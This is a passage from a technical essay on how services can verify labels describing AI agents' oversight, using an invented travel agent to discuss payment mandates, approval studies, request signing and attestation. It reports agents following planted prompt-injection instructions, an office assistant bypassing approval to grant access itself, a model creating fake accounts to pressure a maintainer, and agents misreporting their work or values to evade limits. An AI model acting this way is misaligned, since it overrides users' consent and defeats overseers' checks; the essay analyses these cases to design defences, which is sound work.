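Users also want different limits at different times. Before a long flight, the traveller might raise the limit to $900 so the agent can rebook a missed connection while she is out of reach, then lower it after landing. Northway's label gives the $200 rule as fixed, which is correct only if users can't change it. If they can, the rule belongs with the per-session entries, and the fixed part of the label could give only the default and the range, such as "$200 unless the user chooses another limit, up to $900".

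An out-of-date rule does more harm when the traveller has lowered her limit, because the airline may accept a payment she has just forbidden. If she has raised it, the airline only asks for an approval she no longer requires. Cruz's draft reduces the risk of forbidden payments by keeping tokens short-lived. Its guidelines allow at most ten minutes for tokens that let an agent execute or delete something, and a token the issuer revokes must stop working everywhere within 60 seconds. An agent can make many payments in 60 seconds, so for large sums the airline would do better to ask for a new approval each time.

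Some facts about oversight are the same for every user of a product. If Northway never built an approval step, no traveller can switch one on. A product-wide statement therefore works best as an upper limit on autonomy. Feng and colleagues, for example, propose certificates that give the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate.

### Payments with the human present or absent

Payment companies have gone furthest in turning approval into a document that a service can check. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for logging in. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes a FIDO working group that will also define the boundary between what users do directly and what their agents do.

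AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes, "human present" and "human not present". Both use signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate shows the user's wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor that the agent may pay for it. Either mandate can be closed, covering one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

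With the human present, the Lisbon booking would go as follows:

1. The agent puts together the booking, and the airline signs a statement of the flight and its price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls.
3. The traveller sees the flight and the $480 price and confirms them, for example with her fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
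5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The airline compares the Checkout Mandate with the booking it signed and takes the payment.

If the traveller won't be present for the purchase, she approves a set of limits beforehand, and the trusted surface signs open versions of both mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The airline and the wallet each check the purchase against the limits, and must reject it if they find a limit they don't recognise.

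| Document | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout and Payment Mandates | Not needed | Signed on the user's approval |
| Closed Checkout and Payment Mandates | Signed on the user's approval | Signed by the agent |
| What the user approved | This purchase at this price | Limits on a later purchase |

A person may still have approved a purchase labelled "human not present". The user might limit the price, the merchants, the acceptable items or the payment date. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows up to $200 and the agent buys a pair of shoes for $199. Another example, from Google, is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale.

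Northway could use the two modes to apply its $200 rule. The agent would use an open mandate for small purchases and ask the traveller to sign a closed one when the total would pass $200. AP2's price limit covers a single payment, but if the traveller lets the agent reuse a mandate, she can add a budget for all the payments combined. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total, and her wallet is better placed to do that than the airline.

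The merchant can also require a person's involvement. If the airline can't confirm that a flight meets the traveller's limits, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the final booking. The payment then becomes human-present.

An earlier version of AP2 required the parties to tell the card network and the card's issuer explicitly whether the human was present. In version 0.2, anyone checking a mandate can work this out from the signatures, but not from the word "closed" alone. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a closed mandate may capture either the user's authorisation or the agent's.

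A signature "on the user's approval" may not come from the user's own key. AP2 lets an outside issuer, such as a wallet provider, give the user a credential and vouch for the screen on which she approves purchases. It also lets the agent's provider show her the screen and sign with its own key. In that case, the airline has Northway's attestation that the traveller approved the payment. AP2 requires Northway to keep that key out of the agent's reach, because the protocol's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.

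The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for the whole purchase, describes mandates as evidence of consent that someone may need to check days or months after the sale (UCP, 2026). Card companies don't yet exchange this information routinely. The card-standards body EMVCo is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

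AP2's two modes don't correspond to Feng and colleagues' levels, because a booking at any of the first four levels can end in a human-present payment. The modes also don't cover anything before checkout, so the airline would have excellent evidence that the traveller approved the $480 payment, but none about whether she knew that her agent had held twenty seats beforehand.

### Chains of agents

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

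This makes sense for developers who want to describe how agents work together, but it can mislead a service. Suppose Northway's agent asks a separate hotel agent to book a $300 room. The hotel agent asks its user for approval, but that user is Northway's agent, which approves within milliseconds. The hotel agent could accurately carry the label "level 4, user as approver" even though no person knew about the room. An oversight entry should specify whether a person or an agent gives the approval.

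Now suppose the opposite arrangement, in which the hotel agent never asks anyone for approval and pays with a card that Northway's agent has passed on. Northway's rule requires the traveller's approval, because spending by sub-agents counts towards the $200. If the hotel saw only the label of Northway's agent, it would wrongly conclude that she had agreed.

One cautious solution is to give the whole chain the label of its least supervised member. This would catch the hotel payment, but it would also downgrade the $480 flight that the traveller personally approved, just because another sub-agent had looked up the weather unsupervised. Most long chains would end up with the lowest level.

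It is more accurate to work out the entry for each action, by tracing the request back to the last person who approved something that covers it:

| Action | What happened | Combined oversight entry |
|---|---|---|
| Northway's agent pays $480 for the flight | The traveller approved this payment | User approved this action |
| Hotel agent pays $300 for a room | The traveller approved up to $350 for a hotel | User approved limits only |
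| Hotel agent pays $300 for a room | Northway's agent approved it | No person approved |
| Hotel agent pays $300 for a room | A clerk at the hotel agent's company approved it | A person approved, but not the user |

The clerk needs an entry of his own because he may be checking for stolen cards. He cannot know whether the traveller wants the room.

For this to work, each agent that delegates a task has to pass on the user's rules with it. Cruz requires a sub-agent's token to be narrower than its parent's in at least one of four ways: it permits fewer actions, sets tighter limits, expires sooner or allows fewer further handovers. Cruz doesn't require the sub-agent to keep the parent's approval list, so a labelling scheme should require that separately.

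Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover passing mandates between shopping agents. An open mandate works only with one agent's key, so the hotel agent couldn't use the mandate that the traveller gave to Northway's agent. The hotel agent could find the room and leave Northway's agent to sign for it, or the traveller could approve a separate mandate for the hotel agent. If the hotel agent pays with a card number and supplies no label, the hotel can't trace the request to anyone, and the correct entry for oversight is "unknown".

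## Does a human in the loop make an agent safer to admit?

An airline that gives supervised agents easier access than autonomous ones assumes, with good reason, that the supervised ones do less harm. The traveller may notice that her agent has picked the wrong date. Only she knows whether she wants the $480 flight, so by approving it she gives consent that no automatic check can replace. If something goes wrong later, the person who made the decision can answer for it.

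People do catch agents' errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Participants who took part in these stages could repair flawed plans and mistakes in execution, and the results improved, although in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

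Consent will still matter when agents make fewer mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. The users' idea of a correct result depended partly on taste and often changed as the agent worked. For example, a traveller who asked for the cheapest flight may decide to pay more when she sees that it leaves at 5 a.m.

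These benefits depend on how carefully people give their approval.

### How often people say no

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the user by default before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when nearly every request is harmless. OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to decide whether its programming agent, Codex, may act outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of these requests on the company's internal traffic. Planting a harmful request is a better test of whether a reviewer is careful.

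Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after a tester had answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automatic check meant to replace the requests. Even if real users refused three times as often, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

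In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it run without any manual approval, but also interrupted it more often. So some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A label that listed only approval rules would not show this kind of supervision.

Other users had turned off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, which some users prefer to answering hundreds of requests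 per session.

In its August 2026 post, NIST compares frequent approval requests to MFA bombing, in which an attacker floods someone's phone with login notifications until the victim blindly approves one. Users of agents that ask too often learn to approve just as blindly. NIST warns that relying heavily on approvals can therefore weaken the accountability they are supposed to provide. A signed approval should stop the traveller from later denying that she agreed to a payment. But if she taps "allow" forty times a day without reading, even a genuine signature is poor evidence of what she decided.

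NIST also points out that an agent able to ask its user questions can ask for her password and then impersonate her.

### Visible and hidden errors

Suppose the approval screen shows "Boston to Lisbon, March 4, $480". The traveller will probably notice if the destination is Lima or the price is $4,800. She can't see that the agent passed over the same flight at $390, or that the booking form includes a passport number the agent found in her email.

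*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) separates local violations, which are evident from the request, from cumulative ones, which depend on earlier steps. In the paper's example of a cumulative violation, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file, "report.csv", to the auditor. The request looks acceptable on its own because the user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

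Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them violations. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
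| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped the reviewers, but they took about twice as long and rejected slightly more harmless requests. Given the sample size, the improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be chance. With the full log, reviewers approved 29 of the 80 hidden, cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of the 40 visible, local ones (25%).

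Even with the most basic screen, these volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that every second request was a violation, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. A travel agent's requests will mostly be ordinary, so a rare bad one is easier to miss.

Users let some visible errors through because they don't mind them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these unrequested actions. Of the 34 people in that group, 12 approved $12 of travel insurance, and 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

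Yan counts these as overreach that the supervisor failed to stop. But someone who reads "$12 travel insurance" and accepts it has arguably consented, and an airline would be right to treat the sale as authorised.

Reviewers often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to check code written by an agent. Some of the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the programmers resolved it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking the traveller "Are you sure?" would therefore add little.

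Reviewers may also rely on the agent's own account of its work. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, a user added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items when the cart had only two, and the user believed the log. The researchers later tested a redesigned display on 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

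An agent that an attacker has taken over may give a deliberately misleading account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6 percent of 303 participants noticed when their agent had turned against them.

### When review works best

Knowledge of the subject helps people catch errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

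In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of pathology images, or about 7 percent. This is much better than the results for people approving agents' actions. The tasks were very different, but the experts also had their own estimates to compare with the AI's, because they had made them before seeing its advice. A traveller approving a flight her agent chose has a similar advantage only if she has compared flights herself.

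Reviewers also need enough time. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time the fix itself took. Time pressure didn't make the medical experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

Extra work also makes people less likely to correct an AI's mistakes, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If refusing a poor flight means filling in the search form again, the traveller has a reason to accept it.

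An obvious failure can make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

### Asking less often and showing more

Having the user approve a plan before the agent starts can reduce fatigue. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a promising practice. Users seem to read them, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm plan approval prevents.

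Experiments on plans are less encouraging. Work by He and colleagues suggests that plausible plans misled participants into trusting the agent when it was wrong. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning step in a spreadsheet agent with 24 people. Participants preferred having the planning step and made fewer corrections later, but the finished spreadsheets were about as good as those made without it.

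A plan also has to set limits that the traveller's wallet can check, as AP2's open mandates do.

Rules set in advance don't help much if they only postpone the decision. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. This group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points, than the people who decided on every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Yan's design can't show why this group was more permissive.

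Another remedy is to ask only at important moments, as Northway does when spending would pass $200. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to place checks where they would save the most time overall. Of 48 participants, 81 percent preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time because users could fix an error before the agent built on it. A good moment for the travel agent to ask is after it has held a fare but before it pays, when the traveller can still change her mind at no cost.

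The few remaining requests can then contain more detail. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, and some contain only the question "Allow this action?" Northway could instead show the seller, dates, fare rules and total price, taken from the airline's offer rather than from the agent's summary.

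Northway should also keep a record of what the traveller saw. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 55 percent of violations with one screen and 24 percent with another. If the airline can confirm that the record is genuine, it can judge much better how far to trust her approval.

### When the autonomous agent is safer

An unsupervised agent may deserve more trust than a supervised one if it can do very little, as with the fare tracker that only reads prices. Suppose an attacker hijacks two agents, and each tries to spend $5,000 from a traveller's account. One needs approval for every payment but has no spending limit, while the other needs no approval but the traveller's wallet limits it to $200 in total. If people refuse 76 percent of such requests, as they did with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the supervised agent loses about $1,200 on average,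 while the unsupervised agent can lose at most $200. Approval alone would work as well as the spending limit only if people refused 96 percent of the requests.

Automatic checks can also do better than tired reviewers. Claude Code's check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, and allowed only six that a tester had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because flagged sessions aren't typical and different kinds of users may choose different settings. Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic monitor, and blocking the actions it flagged cut one agent's rate of harmful effects from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent.

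But limits and automatic checks leave gaps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. A $200 cap doesn't stop an agent from holding twenty seats or giving away a passport number, and an automatic check can't determine whether the traveller still wants to go to Lisbon. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

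The airline should therefore want both the traveller's approval for the $480 flight and a spending limit that still applies if she approves something by mistake. For fare searches, it has no good reason to prefer a supervised agent with a payment card to an autonomous one that can only read.

### Better facts for the label

The entries below, with invented values for Northway, would help the airline predict an agent's safety better than a yes-or-no field on oversight.

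| Fact | Example entry | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Limit that holds without approval | The user's wallet pays no more than $900 per trip | It caps the loss when the user approves a mistake |
| Number of requests | Two on a typical trip | People refuse fewer bad requests after answering many |
| What the user saw | Seller, dates, fare rules and price from the airline's offer | Reviewers catch more when they see the details |
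| Who approved | The traveller, who had compared three flights | She had something to judge the offer against |
| Results of tests with planted errors | Users refused 70 of 100 wrong bookings | It measures whether users notice errors |

The enforced limit should count most, because it works even when the traveller isn't paying attention. The test result is the most direct evidence about the reviewers, but the airline needs to know which errors Northway planted and how many ordinary requests came before them. A deployer could get an excellent score by showing its users only ten bookings, five of them with an obvious error such as a destination on the wrong continent.

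## How can a service check that a label is true?

When Northway's agent asks to pay $480, its label may be misleading in several ways. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks:

- Tampering: someone changes the label on its way to the airline, for example by raising the spending limit from $900 to $9,000.
- ID spoofing: an attacker writes a label himself and claims that Northway issued it.
- Instance spoofing: an attacker copies a genuine Northway label and uses it for his own agent.

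Existing technology can deal with all three. An encrypted connection, such as HTTPS, stops outsiders from altering the label in transit. A digital signature exposes a forgery, because only Northway has the private key. Northway can prevent copying by tying the label to one message, so that it fails with any other.

These defences don't help with a fourth problem, which Chan and colleagues set aside. A correctly signed label can still be false, perhaps only because the deployer hasn't kept its documents up to date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so a label that linked to the card would have described an older version. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits.

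Between audits, the airline needs evidence from someone who knows whether each entry is true. Northway can provide it for some entries, the cloud company that runs the agent for others, and the traveller for the approval.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. It works as follows, according to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*:

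1. Northway publishes its public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent sends a request to the airline, Northway's software adds three headers. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key used, and the times at which the signature was made and expires. The last contains the signature.
3. The airline fetches the directory over HTTPS, or uses a copy it has stored, and finds the key.
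4. It checks the signature against the key and the request, and makes sure that the signature hasn't expired.
5. It applies its own rules to that address, for example by allowing 100 searches an hour.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It is not evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the result as a way for a website to establish which service sent a request.

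If the airline already knows Northway's web address, and Northway has kept its private key secret, the airline can conclude that the request came from Northway. But a fraudster can register a similar-looking address, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. A deployer with a bad record can also move to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent either, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

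The signature doesn't identify the instance either, since thousands of copies of the agent may share Northway's key. Northway can put the instance's name, or the whole label, in an extra header and sign that too. The airline would then know that the label came from Northway and that nobody had altered it, but it would still rely on Northway to attach the right label to each copy.

A signature can still be copied to a different request if it covers too little. It must cover at least the airline's domain and the address of the directory. If it covers only these, anyone who captured a signed fare search could attach its signature to a payment request, and the airline's check would succeed until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, which is a long time for a payment. They also recommend signing the type of request and the page it is for, and an agent can also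 sign a hash, a short code computed from the request's contents. For a payment, the airline should require all of these and a number that works only once.

HTTPS hides signatures from eavesdroppers, but not from a proxy that decrypts the traffic before passing it on. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list in October 2025 that he and Jonathan Hoyland worried these signatures might not be secure enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so a copy would fail on any other connection.

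A stolen key is harder to deal with. Northway can remove it from the directory, but a website will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's sample directory. They define no faster way to cancel a key.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The working group was due to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and this version expires on March 5, 2027.

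The charter also excludes much of what a label would contain. The group will not authenticate users, define a vocabulary for bots' intentions or track the bots' reputations. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets the owner of a key publish a purpose and an expected rate of requests, but the signature shows only who made these statements, not whether they are true.

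### A signed grant from the user

A signature from Northway is weak evidence that the traveller wants a flight. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an on-behalf-of flow, in which the agent exchanges the traveller's token for one of its own instead of borrowing her login. The service can then see that an agent is acting and for whom.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) adds a record of what the user agreed to. In its example, a user asks an assistant to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of November 11.

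1. The agent turns the request into a rule that a computer can enforce, with a limit of $50. It sends the rule to an authorisation server, along with evidence of the user's identity and its own.
2. The server shows the user a sentence describing items under $50, the promotion and the deadline.
3. The user clicks to confirm. The server records the sentence, the click and the time, and signs the record.
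4. The server gives the agent a token containing the signed record and a reference to the rule.
5. The server checks the record, and the shop applies the rule to the purchase.

In the example, the authorisation server has an address on the shop's own domain, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the agent's deployer to report what the user saw. The record can also help settle a dispute over who decided that "cheap" meant $50.

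This is good evidence of the limits on an agent's authority, provided that the server identified the right user and that the sentence matched the rule. In the example, the two don't quite match, because the sentence mentions adding items to a cart but the proposed rule checks only that a transaction is no more than $50. An agent could place twenty orders of $49 without breaking the rule. The click is another weak point, because an agent that controls the user's browser may be able to click the button. The draft expired on August 31, 2026.

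When one agent passes work to another, the airline also needs to trace the authority back to the traveller. *HDP* (2026) proposes a record to which each party adds a signed entry, so nobody can remove an earlier entry without being detected. The record shows where the authority came from but doesn't enforce any limits, so even when the record is valid, the airline must still compare the $480 with the amount the traveller allowed.

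The evidence is weaker when the traveller is booking for somebody else. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports how Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated existing government systems at a November 2026 webinar. She rated their proof of who approved an action as strong, their proof of whom the agent acts for as partial, and their proof that someone may represent a company as weak. A way to check that a particular action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

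If the traveller's employer is paying, the airline may therefore know who she is but not whether she is allowed to spend the company's $480. Eichholtzer described three ways to check. The airline could keep its own record of the company's authorised travellers, ask an official register, or accept a signed document that the agent brings with it. Finland already has a register that online services can query in real time. A query would reveal a cancelled permission straight away, whereas a signed document may still look valid after the permission is cancelled. But the register's operator would learn which services the traveller uses.

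### Hashes of the agent's configuration

The grant identifies an agent by name, but Northway can change the software behind the name. A hash can help detect this, because changing a single character of a file changes its hash.

*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) proposes hashing an agent's system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), its tools and, optionally, the model's name and settings. Northway would first send the full configuration to an authorisation server, which would hash it and store the result. Each time the agent needed a token, Northway's software would hash the current configuration and send that hash to the server. The server would issue the token only if the two hashes matched.

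This would catch many honest mistakes. If an engineer deleted the $200 rule from the prompt, the agent would get no more tokens until Northway registered the new version. The hash could also connect an agent to its test results. An auditor could publish the hash of the configuration it had tested, and the airline could check that the agent it was dealing with claimed the same hash.

But after registration the server receives only the hash, which Northway's software computes. If Northway or a hacker alters that software, it can send the registered value no matter what it is running. The value isn't secret, since Goswami's sample token includes it and every service that receives such a token could read it. A private key for each agent makes this harder for an outsider to exploit, but not for Northway.

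By default, the hash covers each tool's name, description and inputs, but not its code. If the $200 rule is in the payment tool's code, an engineer can delete the rule without changing the hash. Goswami also offers an optional hash that includes the code.

The hash doesn't verify which model the agent uses either, because the configuration contains only the model's name. Northway could register Gemini 4 Neon and send the traveller's requests to a cheaper model. A web page can also hijack the agent without changing the hash, because the planted instructions arrive after the agent has started and don't alter the system prompt. Goswami also acknowledges that an attacker who obtains the agent's code and prompts can build an agent with an identical hash. Goswami (2026) revised *Secure Intent Protocol* in June, and that version expires on December 29.

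### Attestation by the machine

The hash would be better evidence if it came from something Northway didn't control. A cloud company is one candidate, because it knows which customer's account the agent runs in. It can give each program a workload token, a signed statement of identity like those SPIFFE issues. Liu and colleagues require such a token when an agent requests authority. Sheffer (2026) announced an IETF draft on signing web requests with these tokens. Signing would protect a request even when it passes through machines that decrypt the traffic.

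A workload token can support the deployer, product and instance entries in the label if the airline trusts the cloud company and recognises its signature. But Northway chose the program's name. If the token identifies "trip-agent-4.2", the cloud company has confirmed only that it started a program registered under that name, not that the program contains an approval step.

Some processors can provide stronger evidence by hashing a program as they load it and signing the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Northway can't forge that signature, so the airline can compare the hash with that of a version that an independent expert has read. If the hashes match and that version contains the $200 rule, the airline has good evidence that the rule was there when the program started.

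*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed security protocol for agents, calls for an agent's identity to include its developer, its operator and a hash of its code. An ordinary encrypted connection conveys none of this. The login extension by Nagabhushanaradhya also has fields for attestations, so a label could include evidence for its claims.

However, the chip can attest only to software on its own machine. Northway's program sends its questions to a Google model running elsewhere, so the model would need a separate attestation. The program may also read its spending limit from a database that the hash doesn't cover. If the traveller runs the agent on an old laptop, there may be no suitable chip and no cloud company to vouch for the agent. Prompt injection also still works, because it doesn't change the program's code.

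### Proof that a person approved

None of this evidence can establish that the traveller agreed to pay $480 at 2:32 p.m. The best way for the service to check is to ask the traveller, as long as the agent can't answer for her.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to documents. When a tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. An agent like that might also press its own "approve" button, which would make the approval worthless.

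The article recommends that risky actions require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a face scan that checks for a live person. Dominic Forrest objects that an agent can use a passkey too. His objection applies to a passkey that the agent can trigger through the traveller's browser, but much less to one that needs her finger on a separate phone.

The traveller's device should also sign the exact terms. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, a company announcement from October 2026, describes a wallet that does this. A website asks the agent for evidence, the agent passes the request to the wallet, and the wallet shows the terms to the user on her device. If she agrees, the wallet signs them and the agent returns the signed terms to the website. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches.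 AP2's closed mandates provide similar protection when the user's own device signs them.

This is the strongest evidence available for the approval entry. It is reliable only if the agent doesn't control the phone, the phone displays the same terms it signs, and the traveller hasn't given someone else the means to unlock it. A drawback of Proof's system is that the business can also receive the user's verified legal identity, even if it is a shop selling socks that, unlike an airline issuing a ticket, doesn't need the user's name.

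The airline must also make sure that one approval can't pay for two tickets. In Biometric Update's example, the service accepts each approval once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost and the agent sends the identical request again, the service returns the same number and doesn't create a second request. Unused approvals expire.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own label

Northway's agent could fill in the label as it works, since it can track its own actions and spending. But if a web page hijacked the agent, the attacker would then control both the payment and its description.

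Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* that information used for security should travel through channels the agent cannot read or write to. They treat the agent as untrusted because it may be confused or hijacked. An agent told to open only one customer's records may open another's by mistake, and if it writes its own log, it may omit the mistake. An agent may also deceive deliberately. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

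Akidau and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the system they describe, built a demonstration with agents that trade shares. A gateway adds the customer's identity to each request, so the agent can't request another customer's portfolio. Separate software records every step and sends a proposed trade to a person if its value is above a dollar limit that the agent isn't given.

The example is close to Northway's $200 rule. As Akidau and colleagues describe it, the check uses an estimate of the trade's value that the agent supplies. They write that a compromised agent can't avoid approval by misreporting this value, because the check happens after the agent has finished. But unless something later compares the estimate with the actual order, an agent could describe a $5,000 trade as a $50 one and stay under the limit, even if it can't tamper with the rule itself.

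Northway should therefore have a separate program write and sign the label. The program would take the price from the airline's offer, the total spent from the payment records, and the approval from the traveller's wallet. The traveller could choose the purpose from a menu, which would replace the agent's summary of what she wants.

The agent shouldn't hold the signing key or the card number. *AI Identity* describes vaults that keep such credentials and give the agent only a reference to them, so an attacker who steals the reference gets nothing usable. A hijacked agent might still ask the vault to make a payment, so the vault needs to check the limits as well.

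All of this protects the airline from Northway's agent but not from Northway itself. Akidau and colleagues assume that whoever runs the platform is honest and has set the rules correctly. An airline that doubts this needs the outside evidence from the cloud company, the chip or the traveller.

### Purpose, attention and the absence of a human

Some entries on a label remain doubtful no matter how many signatures they carry. In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that websites' real problems depend on visitors' intent and behaviour, and that knowing whether a visitor is a human or a bot doesn't solve them. A website can measure behaviour, so an airline can see that an agent said to be booking one trip to Lisbon has requested 3,000 fares. It would have no such evidence against a competitor that collected ten fares a day through each of 300 accounts, all labelled "book travel".

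Checking whether the user paid attention is just as difficult. The traveller's phone can record that the terms were on the screen for four seconds before she touched the sensor. That may be enough time if she chose the flight herself, but far too short if she didn't. A longer time isn't much better evidence, because she may not have been looking at the phone. Tests with planted errors measure how often users notice mistakes in general, so they can't show whether she read this request.

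The absence of a human matters when people disagree about who made a decision. Suppose the traveller wants a refund and says her agent bought the ticket by itself. A signed approval would contradict her, but a missing one wouldn't prove her right, because she may have typed the order into the chat a minute earlier, or watched and let the purchase go through. Northway's log might settle the matter, but only if it is complete and covers every way she could have instructed the agent.

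For similar reasons, an unsigned request doesn't show that the visitor is a person. Meunier and Major stress that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is trying to hide. The same product may sign only some of its requests. OpenAI's Dots signs when it works in the cloud but not when it works on the customer's computer, according to Maynard's *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*. The article is from Akamai, which sells tools for managing such traffic.

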